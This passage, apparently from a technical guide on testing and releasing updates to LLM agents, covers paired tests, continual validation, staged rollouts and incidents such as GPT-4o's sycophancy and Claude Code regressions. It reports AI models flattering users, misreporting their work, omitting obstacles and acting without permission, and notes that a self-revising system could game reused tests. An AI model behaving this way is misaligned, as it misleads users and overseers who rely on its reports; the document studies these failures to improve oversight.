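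The study is small and the researchers call it exploratory. They chose their thresholds by intuition and used Claude's web interface, which doesn't show exact version numbers. One database function from Sonnet 4 passed every test on one day and failed a test of safe encoding on the next. The researchers suspect that the provider made an unannounced change. Ordinary variation between runs could also explain a single failure, since other prompts passed in one run and failed in another.

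Hossain, Chowdhury and Fuad (2026), in *Alteron*, ran a larger comparison on classifiers, which are simpler systems that label text rather than write it. They updated a base model three times, by retraining it, by *distillation* (training a smaller model to imitate it) and by storing each of its numbers in 8 bits.

For each update, the researchers altered texts in ways that should have a predictable effect on the label. For instance, adding spaces should leave the label unchanged, and inserting "not" may reverse it. They then measured how often each version labelled the altered texts correctly, using only texts that both versions had labelled correctly before the change, so that ordinary mistakes on the originals would not affect the comparison.

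Of 81 comparisons, 16 showed a regression, and 11 of those were serious enough under the tool's rules to block a release. The clearest case involved judging whether one sentence follows from another. Retraining raised the model's accuracy from 46.5% to 72.6%, so anyone who looked only at accuracy would have approved the update. But among 7,513 examples that both versions got right, the share of answers that stayed the same when spaces were added fell from 69.1% to 44.7%.

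All 16 regressions came from tests of surface changes such as spaces, capitals and typing errors. Distillation caused the most and 8-bit storage caused one. There was only one model for each update, so it is unclear whether distillation usually causes more regressions or this training run was unlucky. The result also can't show how often updates to a language-model agent cause regressions, because these classifiers are much smaller and do a narrower job.

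### Choosing which cases to rerun

Long conversations are expensive to run and grade, so a team may want to rerun only some of its test cases after each change. Choosing which ones to rerun is called *regression test selection*. If a policy document changes, the impact analysis already shows which cases depend on it. A new model could affect any case, so the impact analysis can't narrow the selection.

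Muse, Briand and colleagues (2026), in *CASPER*, propose a method that begins with a small sample from every part of the suite. They tried it on an agent that repairs faults in software, using 500 real faults from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark:

1. **Run the old version on everything** and keep the logs. From these a program calculates ten features of the agent's behaviour, such as how much of its effort went into testing its own repair.
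2. **Divide the cases into groups**, which the researchers call slices. A search program looks for groups in which the agent behaved similarly and either nearly always succeeded or nearly always failed. Each group had between 5 and 19 cases.
3. **Run the new version on one to four cases from each group.**
4. **Predict which groups got worse.** The prediction uses the change in failures among the sampled cases and the share of the group that they represent. The researchers trained the predictor on earlier changes whose full results they knew.
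5. **Rank the groups.** Those that probably got worse come first, and within each category the groups whose behaviour changed most go to the top.

The researchers tested two changes of model and two changes of prompt:

| Change | Faults repaired before | Faults repaired after | Groups that got worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral Small 2 to Kimi K2 Thinking | 56.4% | 63.4% | 13 of 52 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet to Claude 4.5 Opus | 71.4% | 76.8% | 7 of 52 |
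| New rules for submitting a repair | 56.4% | 50.6% | 28 of 52 |
| New format for the agent's commands | 37.8% | 62.4% | 12 of 60 |

Three of the four changes raised the overall score, but all three made results worse for some groups. Even the new command format, which raised the overall score by almost 25 points, had this effect.

With 52 groups, the sampling step takes 52 to 208 runs instead of 500. Muse and colleagues then scored how early in the ranking the worsened groups appeared. Their ranking scored 8% to 49% better than a random one, and sampling more cases per group usually improved the score.

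The method also misses some regressions. When the researchers tested the predictor on a change it had not seen in training, it caught between 66% and 88% of the groups that got worse. The lowest rate was for the move from Claude Sonnet to Claude Opus, where a team that examined only the groups predicted to get worse would have missed about a third of those that did.

Some of the worsened groups may not reflect a real loss. The researchers counted any increase in failures as a regression, so one unlucky run was enough to mark a group of five as worse. They also built many groups from cases that the old version had just passed, and such a group can only stay the same or get worse on a second run. An unchanged agent would probably have produced some "regressed" groups too. Muse and colleagues also balanced most of their ranking tests so that half the groups had got worse, a split that a team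 would not usually face.

For the refund agent, selection could reduce the work of checking ordinary questions. Staff should still run the 80 refund-limit cases every time, and add a random sample of the other cases to catch changes that the predictor fails to predict. They can't estimate the overall failure rate from cases that a program selected as likely to fail.

### Why repeated updates need stricter rules

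A rule that works well for one update can fail when a team applies it every week. Suppose that a bad update has a 5% chance of passing the test. If developers propose 20 bad updates and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

$$1 - (1 - 0.05)^{20} = 64\%$$

If only five of the 20 are bad, the chance is still 23%. The risk grows with the number of attempts, including those that fail. Wu and colleagues therefore number every attempt and warn that restarting the software must not reset the count.

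They also simulated 2,000 sequences of 40 proposed changes to a program that calculates integrals. In one version, the program adopted any change that looked better on eight sample tasks. In 76.5% of the sequences, it adopted at least one useless or harmful change.

A non-inferiority margin creates another problem, because the shop may accept a small loss with each update. With 10,000 cases and the same rate of disagreement as before, a version that is truly 1 point worse would meet the 2-point margin almost nine times in ten. Five such updates could lower the pass rate from 92% to 87%, even though each comparison with the previous version was sound. A larger test makes this more likely, because it shows more reliably that each small loss is within the margin.

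Statisticians call this gradual decline *bio-creep*. Wu and colleagues report that Feng, Emerson and Simon studied it in 2021 for medical prediction models whose developers keep submitting changes for approval. The remedy is to compare each new version with a fixed baseline as well as with its predecessor, as the FDA recommends for devices. The 2 points are then the total loss allowed since that baseline.

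Test cases also become less reliable with use. This can happen when staff revise a prompt after reading its failures, but it can also happen when they choose the best of several candidates, even if nobody reads the cases. If ten prompts would each pass 92% of requests, and each is tested on a separate random sample of 1,000 cases, the highest score will be about 93.3% on average, with the extra 1.3 points due to luck.

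Sun and colleagues prove how badly a reused test can fail. They construct a version that gives the standard, correct analysis on every stored case but returns a positive result for all other data, so it passes the stored test perfectly and is wrong on every negative case in real use. No honest developer would write such a program, but a system that revises itself to raise its score could move partway towards it.

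### Continual validation

Sun and colleagues designed *continual validation* to deal with all these problems for agents that make statistical decisions. The agent may have to decide whether two drug products deliver the same amount of an active substance, for example. A false positive means declaring them equivalent when they are not. Before each update goes live, the team follows these steps:

1. **Freeze the new version**, so that nobody can adjust it to the test data.
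2. **Simulate new data** in which the correct answer is "no". The team does this for many scenarios. In one of them there are 36 volunteers, a tenth drop out, and the true difference between the products lies exactly at the legal limit.
3. **Run the new version and a fixed reference analysis** on the same data.
4. **Calculate an upper confidence bound** on the new version's false-positive rate in each scenario.
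5. **Deploy the version only if every bound is at or below 4.52%.** Otherwise the current version stays in use, and the developer learns that the update failed.

The fixed reference saves work for the same reason that pairing does in the refund example. The team already has a bound on the reference's error rate, so it only has to add the uncertainty from cases where the two versions disagree. The fixed reference also stops small losses from building up, because the team compares every update with the reference, not just with the previous version.

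The limit of 4.52% comes from two targets. Each decision should have at most a 5% chance of a false positive, and the chance of ever deploying a version above the limit should be at most 0.5%. In the worst case, where such a version always gives a false positive, the total chance of a false positive would be $0.0452 + (1 - 0.0452) \times 0.005 = 0.05$.

To keep the lifetime risk at 0.5%, the team gives each attempt a smaller error allowance than the one before. It reserves 0.1% for mistakes in the bounds on the reference analysis and divides the other 0.4% among the updates. Update number *r* receives

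$$\delta_r = \frac{6}{\pi^2 r^2} \times 0.004$$

The maximum allowed probability of wrongly passing an update is 0.24% for the first update, 0.06% for the second and 0.002% for the tenth. These allowances shrink with the square of the update's number, and $1 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac19 + \dots = \tfrac{\pi^2}{6}$, so they never add up to more than 0.4%, however many updates follow.

Later tests are stricter and need more simulated datasets, but they are still feasible. Under the settings of one experiment below, an update that never outputs "yes" where the reference outputs "no" is guaranteed to pass with about 1,400 simulated datasets per scenario if it is the first update, and about 3,200 if it is the hundredth.

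The researchers tried the method on the drug comparison and on an agent that decides whether to launch new features in a shopping app. Claude Sonnet 5.5 acted as the developer and proposed one update in each of ten rounds, with the aim of detecting more real effects. The table shows how many of the 20 runs under each rule ever deployed a version with a false-positive rate above 5%:

| Rule for accepting an update | Drug comparison | Product launches |
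|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 100% of runs | 60% |
| Accept if it seems to detect more real effects | 100% | 95% |
| Accept if it passes a fixed set of simulated studies | 20% | 0% |
| Choose from a list of settings validated in advance | 0% | 0% |
| Continual validation | 0% | 0% |

Without any check, the highest false-positive rates were 0.098 for the drug comparison and 0.183 for product launches. With continual validation, they were at most 0.045 and 0.044. In the product experiment, accepting any version that seemed to detect more real effects was worse than having no check, and one version's false-positive rate reached 0.817. An agent can always detect more real effects by saying "yes" more often, so a test that rewards only detection encourages false positives.

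The researchers measured *power*, the share of real effects that the agent detects, because a rule that rejected everything would also avoid false positives. They compared it with that of an ideal developer who could see each version's estimated error rate and power and accepted only valid improvements. Continual validation kept 82% of the ideal developer's power in the drug comparison and 96% in the product experiment. The list of settings validated in advance kept 52% and 80%, because it could not include the new decision rules that Claude invented.

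Claude proposed one of those inventions after the validator rejected a plan to check sales data every day. The new rule allowed an early launch only on very strong evidence and adjusted the final threshold to compensate. The resulting agent had a false-positive rate of 0.043 and a power of 0.21. That was 96% of the ideal developer's power, but the agent would still miss about four out of five features that really worked.

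The fixed set of studies had 98% of the ideal power in the product experiment. All six updates that would have exceeded 5% happened to do so in scenarios that the set included. In the drug comparison, the harmful updates went wrong in scenarios outside the set, and some passed.

Continual validation has a similar weakness, because its guarantee covers only the scenarios that the team simulates. When the researchers checked 690 other scenarios for the drug agent, the deployed versions stayed at or below 5% in at least 666. The worst rate was 5.8%, when volunteers dropped out for reasons related to their results. The proof also assumes that the agent can't tell simulated studies from real ones. This assumption may fail if the team builds its simulations by reusing people from old studies, because the same person can then appear twice.

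A shop can easily simulate orders and delivery dates to test the code that calculates a refund. Simulating customers is harder, and someone would have to grade thousands of conversations after every update. The shop can still use the shrinking allowance, accepting less risk of a wrong approval at each update, and test on fresh conversations from recent logs. Suppose it accepts a 5% risk, across all updates, of ever approving an agent whose failure rate exceeds the 2% limit. A test that permits no failures then needs 173 conversations for the first update and 470 for the twentieth, compared with 149 if the shop only ever ran one test.

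### The BRIDGE acceptance gate

Many teams can't simulate their data and have only a limited set of labelled examples, which they use both to choose an update and to judge it. *BRIDGE* (Sunaryono, 2026) proposes a rule for this situation. Sunaryono tested it on models that sort records into categories, such as patients with and without a disease. The updates changed the score at which a model classifies a record as positive, or combined the model with others. The basic version had 173 candidate updates.

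Sunaryono calls an update a *false improvement* if it scores higher on the data used to choose it but no higher on new data. He measured how often this happens when a team accepts every update with a higher score. Across five collections of datasets, between 12.5% and 25.6% of the accepted updates were false improvements. The rate was 38% to 64% among updates that seemed to gain half a point or less, and at most 4% among those that seemed to gain more than 2 points.

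To avoid scoring a candidate on the examples used to choose it, BRIDGE divides 1,800 labelled examples into three parts, picks the best candidate on two of them and scores it on the third. It does this three times, holding out a different part each time, so that every example is used once for scoring. A program then resamples the pooled results 20,000 times to estimate how much the gain could vary by chance. The team accepts the update only if the gain is above half a point in at least 95% of the resamples.

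The share of false improvements among accepted updates fell from 19.1% to 1.1% on 11 datasets that Sunaryono had not used in designing the rule, and from 25.6% to 1.0% on a later collection of 14. However, the gate also rejects real improvements when they are small or uncertain.

The clinical evaluation used 12 prediction tasks and measured *net benefit*, which counts the patients a model correctly identifies and subtracts a penalty for false alarms. If doctors are willing to act on a 10% risk of disease, nine false alarms cancel out one correct identification. A model that finds 60 sick people among 1,000 and raises 180 false alarms therefore has a net benefit of 40 per 1,000. The half-point margin means that an update has to raise net benefit by more than five per 1,000.

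False improvements in these tasks fell from 20.0% to 0%. This is encouraging, but the evidence is limited. Eight of the 12 tasks came from just two American health surveys, and the reduction was no longer statistically clear when Sunaryono used the six data sources as the units of analysis instead of the tasks. The evaluation was also retrospective, so no doctor used the updated models and no patient's treatment changed. Finding no false improvements in a sample also doesn't rule them out, and his upper bounds for the real datasets go as high as 5.4%.

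The methods of Sunaryono and of Sun and colleagues control different risks. BRIDGE limits how often accepted updates turn out to be useless, on average over many tasks. It gives no guarantee for one system that a team updates for years, and a team that keeps reusing the same labels will gradually fit its updates to them. Continual validation gives a lifetime guarantee, but only about errors, and it would accept an update that brings no benefit. A team with both a simulator and labelled data could require each update to pass both methods' tests, because adding a performance requirement doesn't weaken the guarantee about errors.

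The refund agent's new version would fail BRIDGE's final test. It gained 1.0 point, but 5% of resamples would put the gain at −0.6 points or lower, and passing requires that cutoff to be above +0.5. It would be sensible to keep the old version for this reason if the provider were not retiring its model. Since it is, the shop should use the time before the retirement date to fix the 12 refund-limit failures.

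## Releasing in stages and learning from failed updates

Suppose the shop fixes the 12 refund-limit failures and the new version passes every test. The tests still cover only situations that staff imagined or found in old logs. In a *staged release*, the shop sends a small share of traffic to the new version first and increases that share only if checks pass, so a fault that the tests missed harms fewer customers.

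### What each stage can detect

Staff can begin by running the new version *in shadow*, where it receives a copy of every live request but customers see only the old version's replies. This reveals timeouts, replies that other software can't read, and kinds of request missing from the test suite. The shop must connect the shadow version to its copy of the payments server, or customers may receive refunds twice.

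Shadow running is a poor test of long conversations. The customer's next message responds to the old version's reply, so the new version has to continue a conversation it would have handled differently. Staff also can't learn how customers react to the new replies.

The shop has to send some customers, perhaps 5%, to the new version so that staff can read whole conversations, check real refunds and count complaints and handovers. Staff should choose these customers at random and keep each one on the same version, because a conversation that switches halfway through isn't evidence of how either version performs.

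During a soak period, engineers hold the share of traffic sent to the updated version constant for a fixed time. This can expose faults that more traffic would not. For example, ten thousand conversations in one afternoon include none that a customer resumed the next day. If the agent gives the wrong return conditions, the customer may not find out until the warehouse rejects the parcel two weeks later, so a three-day soak period would miss the complaint.

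The shop then widens the release to 25% of customers and later to everyone, which tests the system under heavier load and exposes rarer faults. If a serious fault occurs in 1 of every 1,000 conversations, the chance of it appearing at least once is 19% in 210 conversations and over 98% in 4,200.

### How many conversations reveal a rise in failures

Let $p_0$ be the old version's failure rate and $p_1$ the new one's. The shop wants an 80% chance of noticing the rise and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm. It then needs about

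$$n = \frac{(1.645 + 0.842)^2\,\bigl[p_0(1-p_0) + p_1(1-p_1)\bigr]}{(p_1-p_0)^2}$$

graded conversations from each version. The number 1.645 comes from the false-alarm rate and 0.842 from the chance of detection. The last two columns assume that the shop has 600 refund conversations a day.

| Rise in the failure rate | Conversations from each version | Days with 5% of traffic | Days with 50% of traffic |
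|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 5% | 220 | 7 | 1 |
| 1% to 2% | 1,820 | 61 | 6 |
| 1% to 1.5% | 6,100 | 203 | 20 |

With 5% of traffic on the new version, the shop can find severe damage within a week but would need two months to notice that failures had doubled, so this small stage can't replace the paired test before release. Staff also have to grade these conversations, since a customer who hears the wrong refund period may not know to complain.

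### Conditions for a working rollback

A *rollback* returns customers to the old version, so that version must still be available. A business that uses a hosted model can't keep its own copy. OpenAI plans to remove GPT-5.6 Sol from ChatGPT on 23 December 2026 and generally retires models two generations back, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT-5.6 fans mourn model’s demise as OpenAI confirms retirement date*. The refund agent's old model also has a retirement date. If the staged release takes seven weeks and the shop wants to be able to roll back for another four, the shop must start the release at least eleven weeks before that date.

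The old version also has to work with any changes that remain after a rollback. Suppose the new refund tool sends a reason for each return and the payments server begins to require it. The old tool doesn't send a reason, so every refund would fail after a rollback. Engineers can prevent this by making the server accept refunds with or without a reason until the waiting period ends.

Staff should restore the whole approved configuration. If they restore the model but leave the new prompt in place, they may create a combination that nobody has tested. They also need a list of the customers who used the new version, because a rollback can't recover money or withdraw a promise.

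The shop should set the rollback triggers before the release, when nobody is yet invested in defending it. One completed refund above €200 might end the release immediately. For policy mistakes, staff could grade 200 conversations and roll back at the sixth confirmed mistake. An agent with a failure rate of 1% would set off this trigger by chance about 2% of the time, compared with 21% for a failure rate of 2% and 94% for a failure rate of 5%. The trigger is therefore useful mainly for catching high failure rates. Staff can check the count after every conversation without adding false alarms, because the count never falls.

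Someone on duty must have the authority to roll back a release without asking the manager who wants it. The organisation should also rehearse rollbacks and time them.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, noticeably more *sycophantic*. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

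OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update came about. In one stage of training, the model writes replies to prompts, a set of *reward signals* scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The developers tested candidate changes separately, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. Each looked beneficial alone, and the developers then combined them.

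One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early, tentative assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It wrote that each change "may have played a part".

The combined model then went through the usual review. Its scores on offline tests, which use stored prompts instead of live users, generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an *A/B test*, which gives different versions to different groups of users, and the small group with the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but their concerns were more about tone and style than sycophancy.

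OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but its deployment process did not include a test for sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. The metrics were favourable but the testers had doubts, and OpenAI decided to launch.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. OpenAI monitored it over the following two days, and by Sunday it was clear the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, staff changed the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday they started a full rollback, which took about 24 hours to keep the service stable. Until it finished, some users still had the retrained model with the new system prompt.

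A larger A/B test might only have made OpenAI more confident in its mistake. The test's measures included thumbs-up ratings, which OpenAI had also used in training, so a model that had learned to please people would score well. People seem to like flattery. Tom's Guide's *Vous trouvez ChatGPT trop lèche-bottes ?* describes a Stanford study in which 11 models sided with the person describing a personal dilemma 49% more often than humans did. The 2,400 participants preferred the flattering replies and became more convinced that they were right.

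A tester can check for sycophancy without asking whether users are pleased. One way is to describe the same quarrel twice, writing as each person in turn, and see whether the model sides with whoever is writing. This is an invariance test, and it would have taken little effort to run before launch.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its deployment process and to let problems with deception, reliability or personality block a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B results look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and, in some cases, to let volunteers try a model before launch. It had not announced the April update because it expected the effects to be subtle, but it promised to announce future updates and describe their known limitations.

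### The Claude Code faults of March and April 2026

In spring 2026, users of Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code complained for weeks that it had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the software around the models:

| Change | In force | Models affected |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
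| Caching error that deleted earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Length limit in the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

Anthropic lowered the default effort from high to medium because Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed frozen. In its internal tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results on most tasks but much faster replies. It explained the change to users in the program. When users complained, Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people kept the default. After more complaints, it reversed the change.

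The caching error came from an attempt to make old sessions quicker to resume. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so the reasons for each edit remain available to the model. It also caches recent input, which makes the next request cheaper. The cached input would be gone after an hour of inactivity anyway, so engineers decided to delete old reasoning once, when the user returned.

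Because of the error, the program deleted it on every later turn of the session. Claude kept working but lost more and more of the reasons for what it was doing. Users saw it repeat itself, forget things and choose odd tools. The deletions also prevented later requests from using the cache, which Anthropic thinks explains why some users reached their usage limits early.

The faulty code passed several human and automated reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. The error appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. Two unrelated experiments also made it hard to reproduce. One of them, a change in how the program displayed reasoning, suppressed the error in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested the public build. They needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

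Engineers added the length limit because Opus 4.7 tended to write too much. The limit was 25 words between tool calls and 100 in the final reply, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal tests showed no loss. During the later investigation, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the limit.

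The three changes affected different users at different times, so the complaints looked like normal variation in feedback. One user, Stella Laurenzo, analysed 6,852 session files with 234,760 tool calls and found that Claude had shifted from researching before editing towards editing first. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* notes that Anthropic's account doesn't verify every claim in her audit, but the symptoms she reported fit the causes Anthropic identified.

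Anthropic promised to have more staff use the same build as customers. It also promised to run a broad suite of tests on each model for every system prompt change, keep measuring the effect of individual lines, and restrict model-specific instructions to the model that needs them. For changes that might reduce the quality of Claude's work, it said it would add a soak period and release them gradually.

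InfoQ also reports a Reddit user's claim that the brevity instructions remained after Anthropic said it had removed them. The user quoted the phrase "short and concise", which is not in the limit that Anthropic published, so the user may have been quoting a different instruction. After a rollback, the shop can compare fingerprints to check whether its own prompt matches the earlier version.

### Failures of control, testing and judgement

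Better tests would not have stopped Anthropic from lowering the default reasoning effort, because it already knew about the small loss in quality but misjudged what users would prefer. Offering the new default to a random group first might have revealed this mistake sooner. Anthropic would have needed to listen to complaints as well as count how many people changed the setting, because most people who dislike a default don't look for the menu to change it.

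The caching error was a failure of both testing and change control. The tests apparently didn't include a session that sat idle for an hour and then continued for several turns. Adding one might not have been enough, because staff used different builds from customers and another change hid the error.

Anthropic's tests also missed the effect of the length limit. Suppose two versions of the prompt give different results on 10% of tasks. A paired test would need about 680 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting a loss of three percentage points, again with a 5% false-alarm rate. A smaller suite could easily show no regression, and so could a large one without the tasks that suffer from brevity. Change control also failed, because the limit was meant for Opus 4.7 but reached two older models as well.

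OpenAI tested the GPT-4o model with its changes combined, so the review partly covered how they interacted, but it had no test for the behaviour that went wrong. OpenAI then gave too little weight to the only people who had noticed something. However, a rule that let any vague doubt stop a release would block many good updates.

When testers have doubts, the developer could instead delay the release while someone investigates. The testers who found the model "slightly off" could each have supplied a few conversations that bothered them. Staff might then have noticed that the model agreed with the user in most of those conversations, and written a test for this. Meanwhile, the update could have stayed with the small group that already had it.

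### Turning an incident into a test

An incident can improve the evidence for later releases if staff do more than fix the fault. Suppose a customer asks whether she can return a coat bought in a sale, and the refund agent correctly says no. She asks again in the same chat two hours later, and the agent says yes.

Staff first reproduce the failure by restoring the conversation from a saved state, using the same configuration and waiting two hours before sending the user's last message. The agent gives the wrong answer in 7 of 20 runs. If they had sent the message immediately, they might have seen 20 correct answers and attributed the original failure to chance.

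Then they **add a test**, with variations such as a ten-minute pause, an overnight pause and a different product. They should run it on the faulty version to confirm that it fails there. Anthropic similarly gave its automated code reviewer the changes that had caused the faults. Opus 4.7 found the caching error when it could see all the relevant code, but Opus 4.6 did not, so adding another review with Opus 4.6 would not have caught this error.

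Like other sets of deliberately difficult cases, a collection of past failures can't show how often a model fails in ordinary use. It can also overstate a new model's improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (August 2026) reported results on ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged factual errors. Because the cases in such a set come from older models' errors, a new model that makes just as many errors, but different ones, would score better on it than those older models.

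Next, staff **look for other evidence that the incident undermines**. If every conversation in the acceptance test ran without a pause, the 1,000 results are still valid, but only for uninterrupted conversations. Staff should narrow the claim to those until they have tested conversations that customers leave and come back to later. When the fault lies in the test itself, every score from the same setup is in doubt. On 22 September 2026, for example, OpenAI corrected its published HealthBench scores for GPT-6 Astra because it had misconfigured the evaluation.

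Finally, someone who did not write the fix should **verify it** through the route that customers use. If this person runs the conversation 20 times without a failure, the fix has almost certainly helped, because an agent that still failed 35% of the time would have only about a 1 in 5,500 chance of passing every run. But the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is still 14%, so the shop needs more runs before it can claim the problem is rare. The verifier should also rerun some unrelated tests, because a fix is itself a change.

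### Whether the promised controls worked

OpenAI has added tests for behaviour that its 2025 review didn't cover. *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) introduced benchmarks for emotional reliance, which researchers had been studying outside the deployment process. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (October 2026) included sections on cases flagged by users, obeying restrictions and avoiding deception.

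The clearest sign that such tests affect decisions is OpenAI's decision in September 2026 not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, writes that the model had become less lazy but worse in two ways: it wasn't always honest about what it had or hadn't done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI had promised in 2025 to block models for such behaviour, but it was also under pressure from a series of security incidents, so the promise may not have been the main reason for the decision.

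Nearly two months later OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports. The new models still had problems reporting their work honestly. The blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that they were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles. OpenAI compared them with the last released version, so the finding doesn't show whether GPT-6.2 improved on the version OpenAI held back.

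OpenAI had also faced conflicting test results in August. GPT-5.6 Sol did significantly worse than its predecessor in simulated conversations about self-harm, but OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable replies in experiments with real users. It released the model and promised to keep monitoring. The decision to release is more defensible than the 2025 decision because the experiments measured harmful replies as well as user satisfaction.

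Both results could be true, since the simulations were deliberately difficult. But OpenAI didn't publish the number of relevant conversations in its online experiments. If 1 conversation in 1,000 concerned self-harm, an experiment with 100,000 conversations would include only about 100 about self-harm, too few to notice if the failure rate doubled from 1% to 2%.

In October, OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model for free ChatGPT users, to make its replies shorter and less sycophantic. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) reports that the 29 October version made more factual errors than the 7 October version on all six of OpenAI's measures, though fewer than the August model. On the HealthBench test, replies became about 12% shorter and the score fell from 50.4 to 48.2.

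That score includes an adjustment that favours shorter replies. If OpenAI still used the formula from its August report, the adjustment added about 2.3 points because replies became shorter, so the unadjusted score fell by about 4.5 points. The mental health score fell from 51.73 to 48.68, with a standard error of about 0.97 for the new version. If the old version's error was similar, the drop is more than twice its standard error and unlikely to be due to chance alone.

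OpenAI disclosed these losses, as it had promised in 2025, but its release note gave no comparative results for flattery, so readers could not tell how much the update achieved.

In July 2026, OpenAI overhauled its desktop app all at once, and some workflows that used several agents got worse, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI admits it "didn't get everything quite right" with ChatGPT Work launch*. This didn't break the company's 2025 promises, which concerned models, but OpenAI again learned about regressions from users after a wide release.

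The evidence about Anthropic is more limited. ASCII.jp's *Claude Code、誤って利用制限 影響ユーザーはリセット対応* (2026) reports that on 19 June about 3% of Claude Code's Pro and Max subscribers saw an incorrect usage limit, and some couldn't send messages. Anthropic fixed the fault the same day. It may have reached only 3% because the release was gradual, or because the fault affected only certain accounts. Asianet Newsable's *Claude* describes another incident, in which agents that Claude Code had created to handle parts of a task multiplied uncontrollably and used up customers' allowances. Exame's *Reset de uso do Claude* (2026) reports that in November Anthropic corrected faults that had charged too much usage, but didn't disclose how long they had lasted or how many accounts they had affected.

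These faults mainly concerned usage limits and availability, so they are weak evidence about the controls on prompt changes. They still suggest that testing should cover what each session consumes as well as the quality of answers, especially since the caching error had also drained users' allowances.

Anthropic has also expanded automated code review. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude now writes roughly 90% of Claude Code's code, and that one proposed change went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight. Repeated reviews by similar models may miss the same errors, so the number of rounds is a poor measure of how thoroughly a change was checked. To judge the new release controls, an outsider would need to know what share of users received each change and how long Anthropic waited before releasing it to more users.

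## Putting both kinds of evidence into one assurance case

The shop now has a configuration record, 1,000 graded conversations, an impact analysis for the new model, a paired comparison and the results of a staged release. An assurance case combines this evidence into one argument, so that a manager deciding whether the agent may keep answering customers can see how it fits together and what is missing.

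The argument supports a claim of the form "the system in service fails in this way less often than *p*". For the refund agent's policy claim, the failure is a misstatement of the refund policy and *p* is 2%. Because the claim is about the system in service, the argument needs four supporting claims:

| Supporting claim | What the shop could offer | Method | If the claim is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
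| **Rate:** tests bound the failure rate of configuration *C* | 1,000 graded conversations with an upper bound of 1.9% | Behavioural testing | Staff know what is running but not how often it fails |
| **Use:** the tests represent actual use | Cases drawn at random from recent logs, and a regular count of what customers now ask | Behavioural testing, with monitoring of requests | The bound may be wrong for real customers |
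| **Identity:** what runs is *C*, or differs only in ways shown not to matter | Matching fingerprints, logs of each request's route, impact analysis | Change control, with tests where the design can't settle the matter | The bound may describe a system that is no longer in use |
| **Response:** someone would notice a departure and act on it in time | Alarm drills, an owner on duty, a timed rollback | Both | The main claim may have held at the last check, but nobody knows for how long afterwards |

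Zhao describes a similar argument for a simple safety device and points out that each step holds only under certain conditions. For example, the rate claim is false if the grader misses half of the failures, even if staff have recorded the configuration carefully.

The use claim needs checking both before and after release. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, describes an automotive system called SMIRK, whose developers combined its safety case with a monitor for inputs unlike the training data. The shop can do the equivalent by tracking the share of gift returns in its logs.

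The identity claim requires a definition of the system's boundary. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) recommends also recording how the system can change during the period the claim covers. In its example, a company called RobotCorp uses a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5. RobotCorp assures the agent as configured, and lists the agent as supplied among the things the case relies on but doesn't assure. The shop relies on its model provider in the same way. Readers can see the risk if the shop lists the provider as an assumption, but the identity claim still fails if the provider replaces the model.

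If each of the four claims has a 5% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 20%. Better testing might reduce the chance that the rate claim is false to 1%, but the overall chance could still be as high as 16%.

### When some requests reach an untested configuration

Suppose that tests bound the failure rate of *C* at 0.1%, but a share *m* of requests reaches a configuration that nobody has tested. With no evidence about that configuration, the operator has to allow for the possibility that it fails every time. The worst-case failure rate is then

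$$(1-m)\times 0.001 + m$$

If *m*, the share of requests that are misrouted, is 0.8%, the worst-case failure rate is about 0.9%, nine times the tested bound. If *m* is 16%, the worst case is 16.1%. Anthropic reported these two shares for its misrouted requests in August 2025, but the worst cases are not estimates of the failure rate in that incident or any other, because they assume that every misrouted request may fail.

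More testing of *C* would hardly help. Lowering its bound from 0.1% to 0.01% would take about 30,000 clean trials instead of 3,000. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, this would reduce the worst case only from 0.90% to 0.81%. The operator would gain more by finding the misrouted requests or testing the configuration they reach.

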